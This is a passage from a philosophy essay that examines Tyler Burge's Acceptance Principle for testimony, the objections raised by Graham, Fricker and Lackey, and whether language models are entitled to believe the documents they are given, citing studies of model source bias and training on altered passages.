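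So even if reason has the function of presenting truth to others, it might work like the rabbit's alarm. It could present truth often enough to have that function even if rational speakers said false things more often than true ones.

Burge could reply that Graham's examples all involve biological functions, which serve an organism's needs. Burge distinguishes these from representational functions, which concern truth and accuracy, and denies that the second kind reduces to the first. Perhaps capacities for getting things right must be reliable even if biological functions don't require reliability. But Burge can no longer give this reply the support it needs, because he has changed his mind about perception, the most important example of such a capacity.

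### Passing on beliefs that may be false

Memory usually preserves what a person already believes, so its output is true if the original belief was true. Alvin Goldman calls this kind of process conditionally reliable. Deduction is also conditionally reliable, since a valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true. Perception doesn't start from other beliefs, so if it is reliable at all, its reliability is unconditional.

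In *Content Preservation*, Burge compared testimony to memory. One person's belief passes to another, much as a belief passes from a person's earlier self to her later one. *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) summarises him as claiming that the psychological processes behind verbal communication preserve beliefs and contribute nothing to their justification. *Testimony and A Priori Knowledge* (2007) traces a tension in Burge's theory to the comparison with memory and recommends dropping the comparison. Graham finds the comparison natural, but argues that it causes trouble for Burge. If testimony only passes beliefs on, Burge has to show that speakers' beliefs are mostly true as well as that speakers are sincere.

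Much of what people tell one another they learned by perceiving it. The woman knows about Spokane's weather from having been out in it, so a listener's belief based on what she says is reliable only if her senses are. Burge wrote in the late 1990s that perception is necessarily reliable in normal conditions. If that were true, reason alone could guarantee its reliability in those conditions. By 2003 he had rejected that view, because some perceptual states are not reliably accurate even in normal conditions. He still thinks that perception must be accurate some of the time to represent anything. But if perception is not necessarily reliable, reason alone cannot guarantee the reliability of testimony that depends on it.

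Burge holds that understanding a claim gives the hearer an entitlement of her own, even when the speaker had no good basis for the claim. His theory also makes every entitlement depend on reliability, so he cannot avoid the problem by saying that the hearer inherits whatever warrant the speaker had.

Burge seems to be aware of the difficulty. In a footnote to a later postscript, he says that rationality itself is a reliable route to truth in all circumstances, but he calls it a "complex and deep issue" whether the same holds for a rational being who relies on perception and can use reason to correct it. He needs to settle that issue for his argument to cover testimony about what people have seen and heard. Graham's objection has less force against testimony about mathematics or logic, where the speaker may have relied on reasoning alone. But if the a priori argument covered only such testimony,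 it would apply to only a small part of what people tell each other.

### Truth for oneself and truth for others

Graham's last doubt is directly about sincerity. Burge calls the truth-presenting function of reason "transpersonal" in 1993 and "impersonal" later, and seems to mean the same thing by both words. Graham distinguishes them. For Graham, reason has an impersonal function if its job is to give the thinker true beliefs, whatever she would like to be true. It has a transpersonal function if its job is also to give other people true beliefs through what she says.

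Burge's points about belief support only the impersonal function. The losing scientist must believe the experiment's result, but nothing in the example requires her to announce it. The wife who deceives herself fails to see the truth, which is different from hiding it from someone else.

Graham argues that they don't extend further because assertion is an action and belief is not. People don't decide what to believe in the way they decide what to do, and a belief held against the evidence is a defect in reasoning even if it is useful. Choosing one action over another need not involve any such defect. In an example that Graham takes from David Owens, Susan has a nap instead of a walk in the park because she wants rest more than fresh air. She had a reason to walk, but that doesn't make her nap even partly irrational. Similarly, a person who lies to prevent a great harm can be described as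 having a reason to tell the truth and acting on a stronger reason not to. Described like this, the lie is not a case of reason divided against itself.

Unlike ordinary actions such as baking bread, assertions typically express beliefs, and beliefs do answer to the impersonal function. This gives Burge some support, since one might expect the function to carry over from a belief to its expression. Graham finds this argument suggestive but invalid. He grants that an assertion expresses a state whose function is to be true, but it doesn't follow that the assertion has the function of making someone else's beliefs true.

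This doubt is the most serious one for the a priori argument. The examples of rabbits and sperm cells show that one general premise is false, but Burge might find a narrower one. Even with the problem about perception, his argument still covers at least the testimony that depends only on reasoning. But if reason does not have the function of informing others, he has no answer to the problem he raised himself, and the argument shows only that a speaker has mostly true beliefs, not that the speaker will share them.

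### Which objections reach the principle

None of Graham's doubts counts against the Acceptance Principle itself. People may still be reliably sincere and competent because of how human societies work, and that may entitle hearers to accept what they are told. The principle would then be true but contingent, and people would need experience to find out why it holds.

That would still be a substantial change. An a priori principle applies to any intelligible speaker because it depends only on what reason is. If the principle is contingent, it depends on facts about the speakers and the conditions in which hearers learned to understand them, and anyone applying it to a new kind of speaker would have to ask whether those facts also hold for that speaker.

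Elizabeth Fricker, the best-known defender of the view that hearers must assess speakers before trusting them, answered Burge in "Martians and Meetings" (2006). Its subtitle, "Against Burge's Neo-Kantian Apriorism About Testimony", refers to his idea that the right to accept testimony comes from reason alone. Unlike Graham, Fricker rejects the principle itself as well as Burge's explanation of it. In "Against Gullibility" (1994), she had already denied that hearers have a presumptive right to trust speakers, though she agreed that people gain knowledge from testimony.

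Jennifer Lackey also argues against the principle, using the example of an alien's diary. An extraterrestrial drops a book that appears to be a diary, written in English, about events on its home planet. Lackey says that the finder would not be justified in believing it, since he has no reason to think that it really is in English or that it isn't ironic. Defenders of a right to trust can reply that they have the opposite intuition, that the finder may take the diary at face value until he has a reason not to.

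Burge's argument commits him to something close to that reply. If the diary is intelligible and presents things as true, its author is presumably rational, and it doesn't matter that the diary comes from another planet. Someone can doubt this without siding with Lackey about the stranger from Spokane. If the right to accept testimony depends on how people normally behave, finding an alien's diary might be a sign that conditions are not normal, and so a reason for caution, whereas the stranger's remarks about the weather give no such reason.

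## Does Burge's argument cover documents given to a model?

In Lackey's alien diary case the unfamiliar party is the author, but when a document is given to a language model it is usually the reader. Burge's conditions are the same in both cases. Someone must present the claim as true, the reader must understand it and be capable of holding an entitlement, and there must be no stronger reasons against believing it. Four documents will serve as tests: a tenancy agreement that a user pastes in, a web page that a search system retrieves, a page that another model wrote, and the altered passage in which the United States declares war on Taiwan.

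### Who presents the document as true?

Most of a tenancy agreement creates obligations rather than reporting facts, so it is not testimony. "The tenant shall pay £900 on the first of each month" obliges the tenant to pay because both parties signed, but it does not report that anyone pays. A user who pastes in the agreement and asks when the rent is due is also claiming, usually without saying so, that this is the agreement in force. That claim can be true or false in the ordinary way, and a model that accepts it is taking the word of the person addressing it. This is the closest of the four to the conversation with the woman from Spokane. The user may still be wrong, for instance if they pasted an old draft.

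Someone who writes a web page about the history of a village's bridge presents that history as true to whoever reads it. The writer probably wasn't thinking of models, but Burge's principle doesn't require a speaker to be addressing the hearer, and an overhearer can also be entitled to believe what they hear. It is harder to recognise which pages are assertions. As Graham explains Burge's account, the indicative mood is the default marker of assertion, and a hearer can rely on it unless something overrides it. Satire, fiction and advertising also use the indicative, and the layout, the name of the publication or the place where the reader found the text often overrides the default.

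A search system that copies 200 words into a prompt leaves out much of their context. Burge distinguishes comprehension, the fast and almost automatic grasp of words whose meaning stays constant, from interpretation, which uses knowledge of the context to work out things like who "she" is or whether a remark is a joke. Extracting a passage doesn't affect comprehension, but it removes context needed for interpretation. For example, a reader can understand the sentence "The bridge reopened last year" but can't tell which year it means without the document's date.

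Nobody presents the Taiwan passage as true, since a program produced the sentence and the researchers who supplied it knew it was false. A reader who takes the sentence for somebody's report has misunderstood it. She may still have a right to believe it under Graham's version of the principle, which depends on what the hearer seems to understand, because an altered passage looks exactly like a report.

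The reader cannot get knowledge from the altered sentence, even if it happened to be true. Burge separates the hearer's own warrant from the wider body of warrants along the chain of sources, and knowledge depends on both. In one of Graham's examples, Steve tells Rachel that housecats are smaller than koalas. Rachel has a warrant of her own as soon as she understands and accepts this, but she comes to know it only because Steve had good grounds. The altered sentence has no such grounds behind it, because a program chose "Taiwan" only as a name of the right type.

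### Computer proofs and pages written by models

Burge argues from intelligible speech to a rational source, and from a rational source to truth. The first step is harder to defend for a page written by a language model, because the page can be intelligible while the rationality of its source is in dispute. Burge considered an earlier kind of machine-made text in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). His example was the Four Colour Theorem, the result that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to showing that each of 1,834 finite graphs has a property called reducibility. A supercomputer took more than a month to check them all, and no mathematician can go through that work step by step.

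Some philosophers concluded that the theorem rested on an experiment with a machine. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) explains that Burge disagreed. He held that people are entitled by default to accept the intelligible claims in a print-out, just as they are with a person's claims. They lose this entitlement if they learn that the computer was malfunctioning, but they do not need prior evidence that it was working.

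Duede and Davey argue against applying Burge's conclusion directly to a page written by a model. They think the conclusion depends on the program using the same kinds of reasoning as a human mathematician, only faster. At any moment, Appel and Haken could have said which graph the computer was checking and what it was doing with it. If a neural network instead learned from examples to tell reducible graphs from irreducible ones, made no mistakes in testing, and classified all 1,834 as reducible, the result would be the same, but nobody could say how the network reached it. Duede and Davey hold that the network's record would give mathematicians a strong reason to believe the theorem but not mathematical knowledge of it, and that the same is true of language models' claims.

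They support this with Burge's own example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. Burge denies that listeners have the kind of warrant for believing the genius that Appel and Haken have for believing their computer, although a good track record could give them a different kind. (Duede and Davey add that this other kind would fall short of knowledge, and acknowledge that Burge might not agree.)

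The example shows less about ordinary documents than about proofs. The woman from Spokane is opaque too, since her listener has no idea how her memory works, but he may believe her because she is a rational being who has reasons for her beliefs. The genius is also such a being, which suggests that a listener could accept his theorem on his word, though without the special warrant that comes from mathematical reasons the listener can recognise as such. Opacity alone therefore does not defeat the Acceptance Principle. The print-out has rationality behind it because people designed the program to carry out their reasoning, and the theorem does because the genius is rational. A page written by a model needs rationality behind it in one of these two ways.

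If the model reasons when it writes, its page has a rational source in the sense Burge needs, but whether it does is unsettled. If it doesn't, the support has to come from the people who wrote the training text. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) argues that if people corrected their writing against the facts, some effects of those corrections can survive in a model that learned from it. He calls this derivative answerability and distinguishes it from live answerability, in which a new mismatch with the facts can still change what the system produces.

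Reynolds illustrates the difference with the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". When a calibrated instrument produces the figure, logs and later checks can expose an error. A text-only model may produce a sentence with the same meaning because figures like this are common in laboratory reports, even though nothing about this sample affected its output. So a fluent page is good evidence that rational people wrote the training data, but much weaker evidence that any of them had grounds for the claim on the page. Models that run code or look things up are in a better position, because a failed test or a newly found record can change what they write, but a reader often can't tell from the page which kind of system produced it.

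Burge could reply that intelligible speech is only a sign of a rational source, and that signs allow exceptions. But a sign becomes less useful as the exceptions multiply. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI partly or fully generates about 9% of articles published by US news organisations. The retrieved page about the bridge could be one of these AI-generated articles, so the two test cases overlap.

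A person can also take responsibility for text that a model wrote. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. If an editor checks a machine-drafted article and publishes it under the newspaper's name, someone is presenting it as true, and readers can treat it like any other article. When one model writes a summary and passes it directly to another, there may be no such person. Petruzella (2026) points out that people nonetheless treat AI outputs as testimony in many areas, by challenging them, accepting corrections and citing them as sources. He also uses a distinction from Miranda Fricker (not the Elizabeth Fricker who answered Burge) between an informant, who tells people things, and a mere source, such as tree rings, from which they extract information. He argues that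 it is inconsistent to treat AI outputs as testimony except when they concern a model's inner states, but he does not claim that the everyday practice is justified.

### Can a model be the "person" who is entitled?

Burge's principle describes what a person is entitled to accept. He has long opposed what he calls hyper-intellectualization, the tendency to require that people be able to understand or defend the basis of their beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks some nonhuman animals probably have reasons for their perceptual beliefs, although they cannot reflect on them. A model's inability to explain why it may trust a document would therefore not disqualify it from being entitled to accept what the document says.

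Burge's other requirements are harder for a model to meet. An entitlement belongs to a belief, and he holds that capacities for forming beliefs have the function of forming true ones. The working definition of belief is a pattern in a model's behavior, which need not come from a capacity with that function. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* similarly uses the word to describe how a system responds, without commitment to mental states. Defining belief this way is enough for asking how a model ought to treat sources, but it doesn't establish that the model has any entitlement.

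Another question is whether a model's states are about the world at all. Burge is best known for anti-individualism, the thesis that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on things outside the person. Someone can think about arthritis while badly misunderstanding the disease, and can acquire some concepts by communicating with others. This gives some support to the idea that a system that learned from human writing could have states about the world. But on the encyclopedia's account, such concepts also depend, in ways that nobody fully understands, on more basic perceptual concepts, which a model trained only on text lacks, though many current models also process images. Reynolds reports that several recent philosophers defend the view that a language model's words can refer to things. He does not dispute this, but argues that such a system may still be unable to detect and repair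 its own new mistakes.

A better candidate may be the model together with its search system, tools and checkers. Reynolds calls this combination an arrangement and attributes the capacity for correction to it rather than to the model alone, though he adds that an arrangement need not be a thinker. Marchal and colleagues leave open whether AI systems have justified beliefs as people do. They define an epistemic agent as something that pursues knowledge-related goals on its own and shapes the information around it.

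Even if a model can have beliefs in a sense close enough to Burge's for the question of entitlement to arise, how it acquired its habit of believing documents could still count against its entitlement to believe them.

### The argument from origin

The suspicion about reading-comprehension training amounts to the following argument:

1. Models formed their habit of accepting documents in training that rewarded acceptance whether or not the document was true.
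2. A habit formed in this way does not track the truth.
3. A habit that does not track the truth gives no entitlement.
4. So models are not entitled to the beliefs they form by accepting documents.

The opening premise is accurate for datasets such as SQuAD, where the answer marked correct was whatever the paragraph gave. It is also roughly accurate for pretraining, which includes novels as well as histories and probably accounts for more of models' habit of believing supplied documents.

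The argument needs "track the truth" to mean two things. The first is that the model would not have accepted the claim if it had been false, a condition similar to one in Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A model trained only on gold passages fails this condition, since it would have accepted "magnetism" as readily as "gravity". But Burge's entitlement does not require it. The listener would also have believed the woman from Spokane if she had lied about her home town. Burge requires only that the capacity produce mostly true beliefs in normal conditions, and a habit can do that without being sensitive to each falsehood. If "track the truth" means being reliable in this second way, the argument's second premise does not follow from the first.

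The most direct reply is that the passages were mostly true. If normal conditions are the ones that explain how a capacity was formed, this habit's normal conditions were mostly paragraphs from popular Wikipedia articles, and a reader who believed them all would have been right nearly every time. By Burge's standard, the habit was reliable where it was formed, so the model would keep its entitlement even if somebody later moved it to the open web, just as the newcomer keeps his in the town whose residents mislead him.

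A critic may object that the model's habit of accepting passages is at best conditionally reliable, like memory, and that the credit for the truth of those passages belongs to Wikipedia's editors. This is correct, but it applies to people as well. Hearers add nothing to the truth of what speakers tell them, and Burge's theory requires only that speakers be mostly right in the conditions that formed the hearer's capacity. The objection does show that the model's entitlement depends on whether the passages it was trained on were mostly true, which developers can change.

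Longpre and colleagues enlarged their training set by 25% with altered copies of its passages, so one passage in five was false about the question asked. Suppose that all the original passages are true, and that for every 100 questions the model remembers the right answer to 80, a wrong answer to 10 and nothing for the other 10. A model that believes every passage will have true beliefs in 100 cases out of 125, or 80%, which still sounds reliable.

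The result is very different for conflicts, where the passage disagrees with the model's memory. The 100 original passages produce 10 conflicts, all on questions where the model's memory is wrong. The 25 altered copies produce 22.5 on average, because the substitute contradicts whatever answer the model remembers, and the passage is wrong in all of these. So the passage is right in 10 of 32.5 conflicts, or about 31%, compared with 100% before the altered copies were added.

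| Passages in training | Conflicts per 100 questions | Passage right in conflicts | Passage right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| With altered copies | 32.5 | 31% | 80% |

The same training therefore produces a habit that is reliable if we describe it as "believing passages" and unreliable if we describe it as "believing passages over one's own memory". Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem, and it affects every theory that ties the right to believe to reliability. Here there is good reason to choose the narrower description, because overriding a memory is a distinct thing for a model to learn, and altered passages exist to teach it. On that description, the argument from origin succeeds against altered-passage training, at least for a model that remembers as much as the one in the example, but not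 against training on gold passages. The only fault of gold passages on Burge's theory is that they gave the model no practice with falsehood.

### Does the hearer's history matter at all?

A defender of Burge can answer more radically that it makes no difference how the hearer came to be trusting, because Burge's a priori argument goes from the claim to its source. It would be odd to tell the child whose father describes Australia that he isn't entitled to believe the description because he learned to trust by being praised for agreeing.

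This is a fair reading of the argument Burge gave in 1993. His later theory makes the reply harder to defend, because it also requires the hearer's capacity to work normally and to be reliable in the conditions that formed it. Burge can hold both views if reason alone guarantees that speakers are mostly truthful in any such conditions, because every hearer who understands speech would then have the right kind of history. But if speakers' truthfulness depends on how human societies work, as Graham thinks it may, we have to examine the history of a hearer formed elsewhere. A model trained on altered passages was formed partly by text that nobody presented as true, so even an a priori guarantee about speakers doesn't cover those passages.

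A related problem is that the question of entitlement arises only if a model has the function of believing truly, and training may not give it that function. On Graham's account, camouflage has the function of hiding animals because that effect explains why it exists. If the same holds for trained habits, the function of accepting a gold passage is to produce the marked answer, since that is what reduced the loss. The marked answers were also true, but a habit can form alongside true beliefs without having the function of producing them. Burge denies that capacities for representing the world get their functions in this biological way, but that denial does not explain how a trained model could come to have the function of believing truly.

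### Human credulity also has a causal history

People did not reason their way into trusting others. Reid thought that children are credulous by nature, and they never assess the causes of that credulity. If an unreasoned origin were enough to remove an entitlement, children would not be entitled to believe what they are told. The argument from origin therefore needs a feature of models' training that human development lacks.

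Experiments on reading make people look even more like models. In "You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read" (1993), the psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone had people read crime reports on a screen. The readers knew that statements in red were false. Some also had to watch for a particular digit in a stream of numbers while reading. These distracted readers recommended much longer prison sentences when the false statements made a crime sound worse than when they made it sound milder. The false statements made little difference to readers who could concentrate. Gilbert and his colleagues concluded that understanding a claim includes accepting it at first, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort and can fail.

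Tobias Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann (2009) dispute how general this is. In "You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read", they found that readers who already knew enough about the subject rejected false statements quickly, even when distracted. Similarly, current models accept false passages much less often when the passages concern facts they learned in training.

Children and models differ in what happens after they first trust a claim. A child who believes everything soon hears a joke, a lie or an honest mistake and finds out, sometimes painfully, that it wasn't true. The conditions that form an adult's capacity to take in speech therefore include many false claims, along with evidence that they were false. A model trained on gold passages meets no such cases in that training. Its weights also stop changing once training ends, so it learns nothing from a false document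 that would help it judge later ones. Models can pick up some wariness from pretraining text, which contains many arguments about who is lying, but reading about deception is different from being corrected after believing a false claim.

### Reasons that a hearer never notices

The Acceptance Principle gives a right to believe "unless there are stronger reasons not to", and these reasons are better read as the ones a hearer already has, whether or not she uses them. If only the reasons she notices counted, less attentive hearers would have wider entitlements, and a model trained never to notice a reason would be entitled to believe everything it reads. If every reason that exists anywhere counted, the newcomer would lose his right as soon as one resident lied, because the truth is on record somewhere, and Burge doesn't accept that result. Some philosophers, including Lackey, also count reasons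 that a hearer ought to have had.

On this reading, a model that has learned who fought in 1917 has a strong reason to reject the Taiwan passage, so it isn't entitled to believe the passage even if it never compares the passage with what it has learned. It is entitled to believe the passage about the village bridge, because it has no reason to doubt it. Burge's principle also requires the reasons for doubt to be "stronger", and an old memory of who runs Twitter is only a weak reason to doubt a newer passage.

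Elizabeth Fricker asks for more than this. In "Against Gullibility" she argued that a hearer should monitor a speaker throughout a conversation, so that the hearer would notice any signs of untrustworthiness and respond to them. She thought that defenders of a default right to trust omit this requirement and so license gullibility.

Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson (2006) replied in "Monitoring and Anti-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony" that defenders of a default right can accept the monitoring requirement. A hearer who is sensitive to warning signs believes fewer falsehoods, so monitoring can help make her acceptance reliable. She still needs no positive evidence that this speaker is honest. A critic could answer that someone who has watched for warning signs and found none has some evidence of honesty, which would make the two positions hard to tell apart in practice.

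Goldberg and Henderson's defence works for people because people learn to understand speech among some liars. It fails for a model whose training passages were all true. Monitoring would not have made that model more reliable during training, just as noticing signs of unreliability could not have lowered its loss. So if reliability is the only reason to require monitoring, Burge's theory does not require it of such a model, even though the model needs it more than other hearers do. This is a serious difficulty for applying the theory to models unchanged.

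Burge can deal with this. For him, being rational includes being able to correct one's errors, and a hearer who could never register a reason against a claim would lack that ability. Such a hearer would not be the kind of person the principle covers, however reliable its training conditions were. Monitoring then becomes a condition on who can have the entitlement, and the number of liars in the hearer's past no longer matters.

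Current models are not such hearers. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) found that models' internal activations differ between texts that people find trustworthy and texts they do not, and that simple probes can detect the difference. Most of this signal came from pretraining, and further training refined it. It was most closely associated with appraisals of fairness, certainty and the writer taking responsibility. A model therefore has information it could use to monitor what it reads, but these cues only reflect how trustworthy a text seems, so a confident false page would score well on certainty.

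A model can have the cue and still not use it properly, as Ashkinaze and colleagues found with news sites. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested how models' confidence changes with different kinds of evidence. The models were confident and correct when given accurate, relevant evidence, but their responses were inconsistent when the evidence conflicted. Irrelevant evidence made them less confident and less accurate, though it should have left their confidence unchanged. A model like this can't weigh which reasons are stronger, which the clause requires it to do.

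Models also react to sources in ways that are hard to justify. In a preregistered study that *Epistemic Constitutionalism* describes, GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of an argument about national security at 0.359 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when the same text was attributed to College Republicans. For an argument about civil rights, the two ratings were almost equal, at 0.742 and 0.721. One supported explanation is that the model rates an argument lower when the source seems unlikely to have made it. A careful reader should notice such a mismatch because the attribution may be false, but that has no bearing on how strong the argument is.

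In an exploratory audit by the same author, Claude Sonnet 4 responded in opposite ways to mismatches between an argument and the views of the person it was attributed to. It lowered its rating of an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public borrowing when the argument was attributed to a politician whose party favours public investment. In a separate run, it raised its rating of an argument for reforming the limit when the argument was attributed to a fiscal conservative, since he seemed to be arguing against his own position. Either response could be sensible in some circumstances, but the model gave no reason for treating the two cases differently.

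Fricker's condition is easy to test experimentally because it concerns what would happen if a warning sign were present. A researcher can give a model the same document with and without a sign, such as an impossible date or an author with a financial interest, and see whether the model's acceptance of the document changes by about as much as it should.

### A norm for the model, its designers or its users

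Burge's principle gives permission to the believer. Applied to a model, it would mean that the model does nothing wrong in believing the web page about the bridge when nothing counts against it. It would not mean that the belief is true or that anybody should rely on it. It also allows caution, since someone who may believe a stranger doesn't have to.

A model's designers are in a different position from the model because they choose how readily it believes documents. They also know things it may not, such as how it was trained, that searches return outdated pages, and that some people plant false documents. The newcomer may blamelessly believe the residents of a town that misleads strangers, but someone who knows about the town and sends him there without a warning cannot use his innocence as an excuse. So even if a model were entitled to believe its documents, its developers could not cite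 that entitlement to show that they had built the model well. They have to ask how often the documents it will actually receive are false and how much harm each kind of mistake does, but Burge's theory deliberately sets actual conditions aside.

The answers differ for the four documents. A model that questioned every clause of a user's tenancy agreement would be a nuisance, and the user usually knows better than the model whether the agreement is genuine. Search results come from strangers whom the user did not choose. When models pass summaries to each other, designers can sometimes record where each claim came from, which would restore part of the chain that Burge thinks knowledge depends on. Marchal and colleagues recommend technical systems for tracking provenance as one way to make AI agents trustworthy, along with demonstrated competence and claims that others can verify or disprove.

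The model's answer adds a link to the chain, and users often have not seen the document behind it. Suppose that 90% of the retrieved pages are right about the question asked, and that the model reports them accurately 95% of the time. Ignoring misreports that happen to be true, about 86% of its answers are correct. A user who knows only the 95% figure will trust the model too much. If the user also accepts the answer because nothing counts against it, the user and the model are both relying on a permission to believe by default, and neither has checked the grounds for what the page says.

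Whether the user's own acceptance falls under Burge's principle depends on whether a model is a rational source. If Sparrow et al. are right, the user needs a person who answers for the claim. Marchal and colleagues mention a more permissive view, on which a system need not understand what it reports as long as it reliably gets things right. On that view, a user could rely on the system's record. For mathematics, Duede and Davey propose having a transparent program check a model's proof, so that the mathematician trusts the checker rather than the model. This works even when the proof is too long for anyone to read. There is no such checker for the date when a village built its bridge, but a user can ask for the page and see who wrote it. With the tenancy agreement, the user already has the document and can read the clause.

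## What would demanding positive reasons first require of a model?

A model that followed Burge's principle could believe a web page about a village bridge as long as nothing counted against it. On the positive-reasons view, the model would first need a positive reason to believe the page. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view places a much greater burden on the person who receives testimony than its rival does.

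The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives a standard formulation of the view, which adds that the positive reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The main argument for demanding such reasons is that otherwise a reader could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website simply because she knew nothing about him. Few people would defend that belief, and a model connected to a search system faces the same situation many times a day.

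### Weighing a report against what one already knows

Hume thought people should trust reports of a certain kind only as far as experience has shown such reports to match the facts. He still considered testimony an important source of belief. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes him calling reasoning from testimony "even necessary to human life".

In his 1748 essay on miracles, Hume applied this to a witness who reports that a dead man came back to life. He said the hearer should weigh the chance that the witness is lying or mistaken against the chance that the event happened, and believe whichever is more likely.

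A conflict between a document and a model's stored knowledge calls for the same comparison. Suppose that documents of a certain kind are right with probability *r* and the model's stored answer is right with probability *s*. If their errors are independent and one of the two answers is correct, the odds in favor of the document are

*r*(1 − *s*) to *s*(1 − *r*).

With *r* at 95% in both of the earlier conflicts, the Taiwan passage has about a 2% chance of being right if the model's memory of who fought in 1917 is 99.9% reliable. If the model's memory of who runs Twitter has only a 70% chance of still being correct, the newer passage has an 89% chance of being right. These figures are invented, but they show how the same rule can reject the first passage and accept the second.

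Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, cautions that *r* should be the hearer's estimate of the speaker before the surprising claim. If the hearer lowers *r* because the claim is surprising, the claim's improbability counts against it twice.

Burge could accept all of this, since his principle also requires a hearer to yield to stronger reasons. But when the hearer has no estimate of *r*, Burge lets her believe anyway, while Hume wants her to get one from experience.

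### Trusting testimony in general and trusting this source now

Philosophers disagree about what the estimate should cover. Global reductionists think a hearer needs reasons to believe that testimony is reliable in general. Since most of what people tell her is true, she may infer that a friend who says he has a puppy does have one. Local reductionists think she needs reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, such as the friend's record of being right about his pets. For the bridge page, a global reason would be that most search results are accurate. A local reason would be that the county archive published the page and holds the building records.

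Fricker defends the local version. In her view, the general claim is neither necessary nor sufficient, because testimony is a "rag-bag" category. A person who is wrong about most things can still be right about what she had for breakfast, and a reliable person can be wrong about a subject that upsets her. So Fricker asks whether a speaker is trustworthy about a particular utterance. The speaker must be sincere, and she must be competent on the point, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. By this standard, a shop's website could deserve trust about its opening hours but not about its competitors' prices.

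A track record is one way to judge this, but Fricker thinks it is better to understand why the speaker made the claim. Her example is Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects food from the farmer every morning until the farmer kills it. If the chicken had tried to understand why the farmer fed it, it would have been less surprised. A product review site with years of accurate reviews could mislead a reader in the same way after a manufacturer buys it.

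Fricker's demands on ordinary hearers are modest. A hearer may assume that a speaker is sincere while staying alert for signs that she isn't. He may also assume that she is competent on matters people nearly always get right, which include familiar objects in front of them, very recent events in their lives, and basic facts such as their names and where they work. So Fricker's hearer can also believe that the woman grew up in Spokane, as long as he stays alert. On most other subjects, he needs to know something about the speaker's competence.

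Under these rules, a model could believe a user who says a tenancy agreement is the one in force, since people usually know which home they rent. But it would need to know something about the bridge page's author before accepting the date given there, because people often get local history wrong.

Fricker also thinks her defaults hold because nearly all apparently sincere remarks in a community are sincere, and because people are nearly always right about everyday matters. The defaults would lapse in a community where this was not so. A model's designers therefore cannot extend them from conversation to search results without checking that the same conditions hold for search results.

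Documents also lack most of the signs that Fricker relies on to detect insincerity, such as a speaker's tone and manner. *Conspiracies and Lyes* (Faulkner 1998) uses the term "fossilised testimony" for a written or recorded statement that outlasts the speaker. People know from Plato that Socrates spent a month in prison after his death sentence, but they can't observe Plato's manner as he tells the story. Readers of such testimony have to judge it by who wrote it, when, why, and whether independent records agree.

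Source information of this kind is useful only to a reader that handles it well. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* argues that ignoring the source is reasonable when a reader can check a claim directly, but wastes evidence when she can't. It also reports that, in another study, a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the statement had no author to 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the Chinese government's position. That may be a reason to doubt the attribution, but hardly a reason to reject the statement. A model required to consider sources first would give more weight to judgements like this one.

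### Children and trained models

The best-known objection to the positive-reasons view concerns small children. A three-year-old learns a great deal from her parents but hasn't lived long enough to check their track record. According to Graham (2018), in *Formulating reductionism about testimonial warrant and the challenge from childhood testimony*, the view requires a hearer to have reasons to trust the speaker, to be justified in holding those reasons without relying on testimony, and to actively use them. Graham argues that young children do none of this and still have a right to believe what people tell them.

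Fricker's 1994 paper describes young children as "simple trusters", who cannot yet conceive that what someone tells them might be false. She excluded them from her account, and later proposed that adults need positive reasons but children do not. *Testimony and the Infant/Child Objection* (Lackey 2005) argues that if the objection that young children cannot have positive reasons defeats the view that hearers need them, a version of it also defeats the rival view. The rival view lets a hearer believe what she is told only when she has no good reason for doubt, and a child who cannot understand reasons for trust presumably cannot understand reasons for doubt either.

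Children may also be more discerning than the objection assumes. Psychological research discussed in *Entitled to Trust?* (2012) shows that children tend to trust testimony from an early age, but also respond to inaccurate messages, signs that a speaker is unreliable, and positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. Graham considers both Lackey's argument and this kind of evidence, and thinks neither saves the positive-reasons view.

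Even if small children are exempt from needing positive reasons to believe what they are told, a trained model is not. By the time it receives a document, it already knows a lot about sources, such as that newspapers print corrections, sellers praise their own products and old pages go out of date. During pretraining the model was closer to simply trusting what it was given, but once trained it has the reasons that a small child lacks.

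A model often fails to use its reasons to trust a source, however. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested could rate news sites moderately well, but their answers barely reflected these judgments until someone asked for the ratings. Lackey's argument therefore applies to such models more clearly than to children. A model that doesn't use its reasons to trust a source probably doesn't use its reasons to doubt the source either, and Burge's principle requires it to use its reasons for doubt.

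Asking a model to state its reasons would not fix this. Fricker thinks a hearer must be able to defend her belief, although "she seemed perfectly normal" can be enough. A model can write such a sentence about any document. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4 in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, the model wrote at the end of one conversation that an argument's strength does not depend on who makes it, and at the end of another it stressed the importance of considering the source. The paper warns that a written explanation may not reflect the computation that produced a rating.

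### Reasons that themselves come from text

A second objection is that nobody can check testimony in general without relying on testimony. To find out whether Alice usually tells the truth, a hearer might ask Bill, and to find out about Bill she might ask Carly. She then has to either go back to someone she has already asked or keep asking new people forever. She could check some claims herself, but nobody has the time or equipment to check most of history, medicine and biology.

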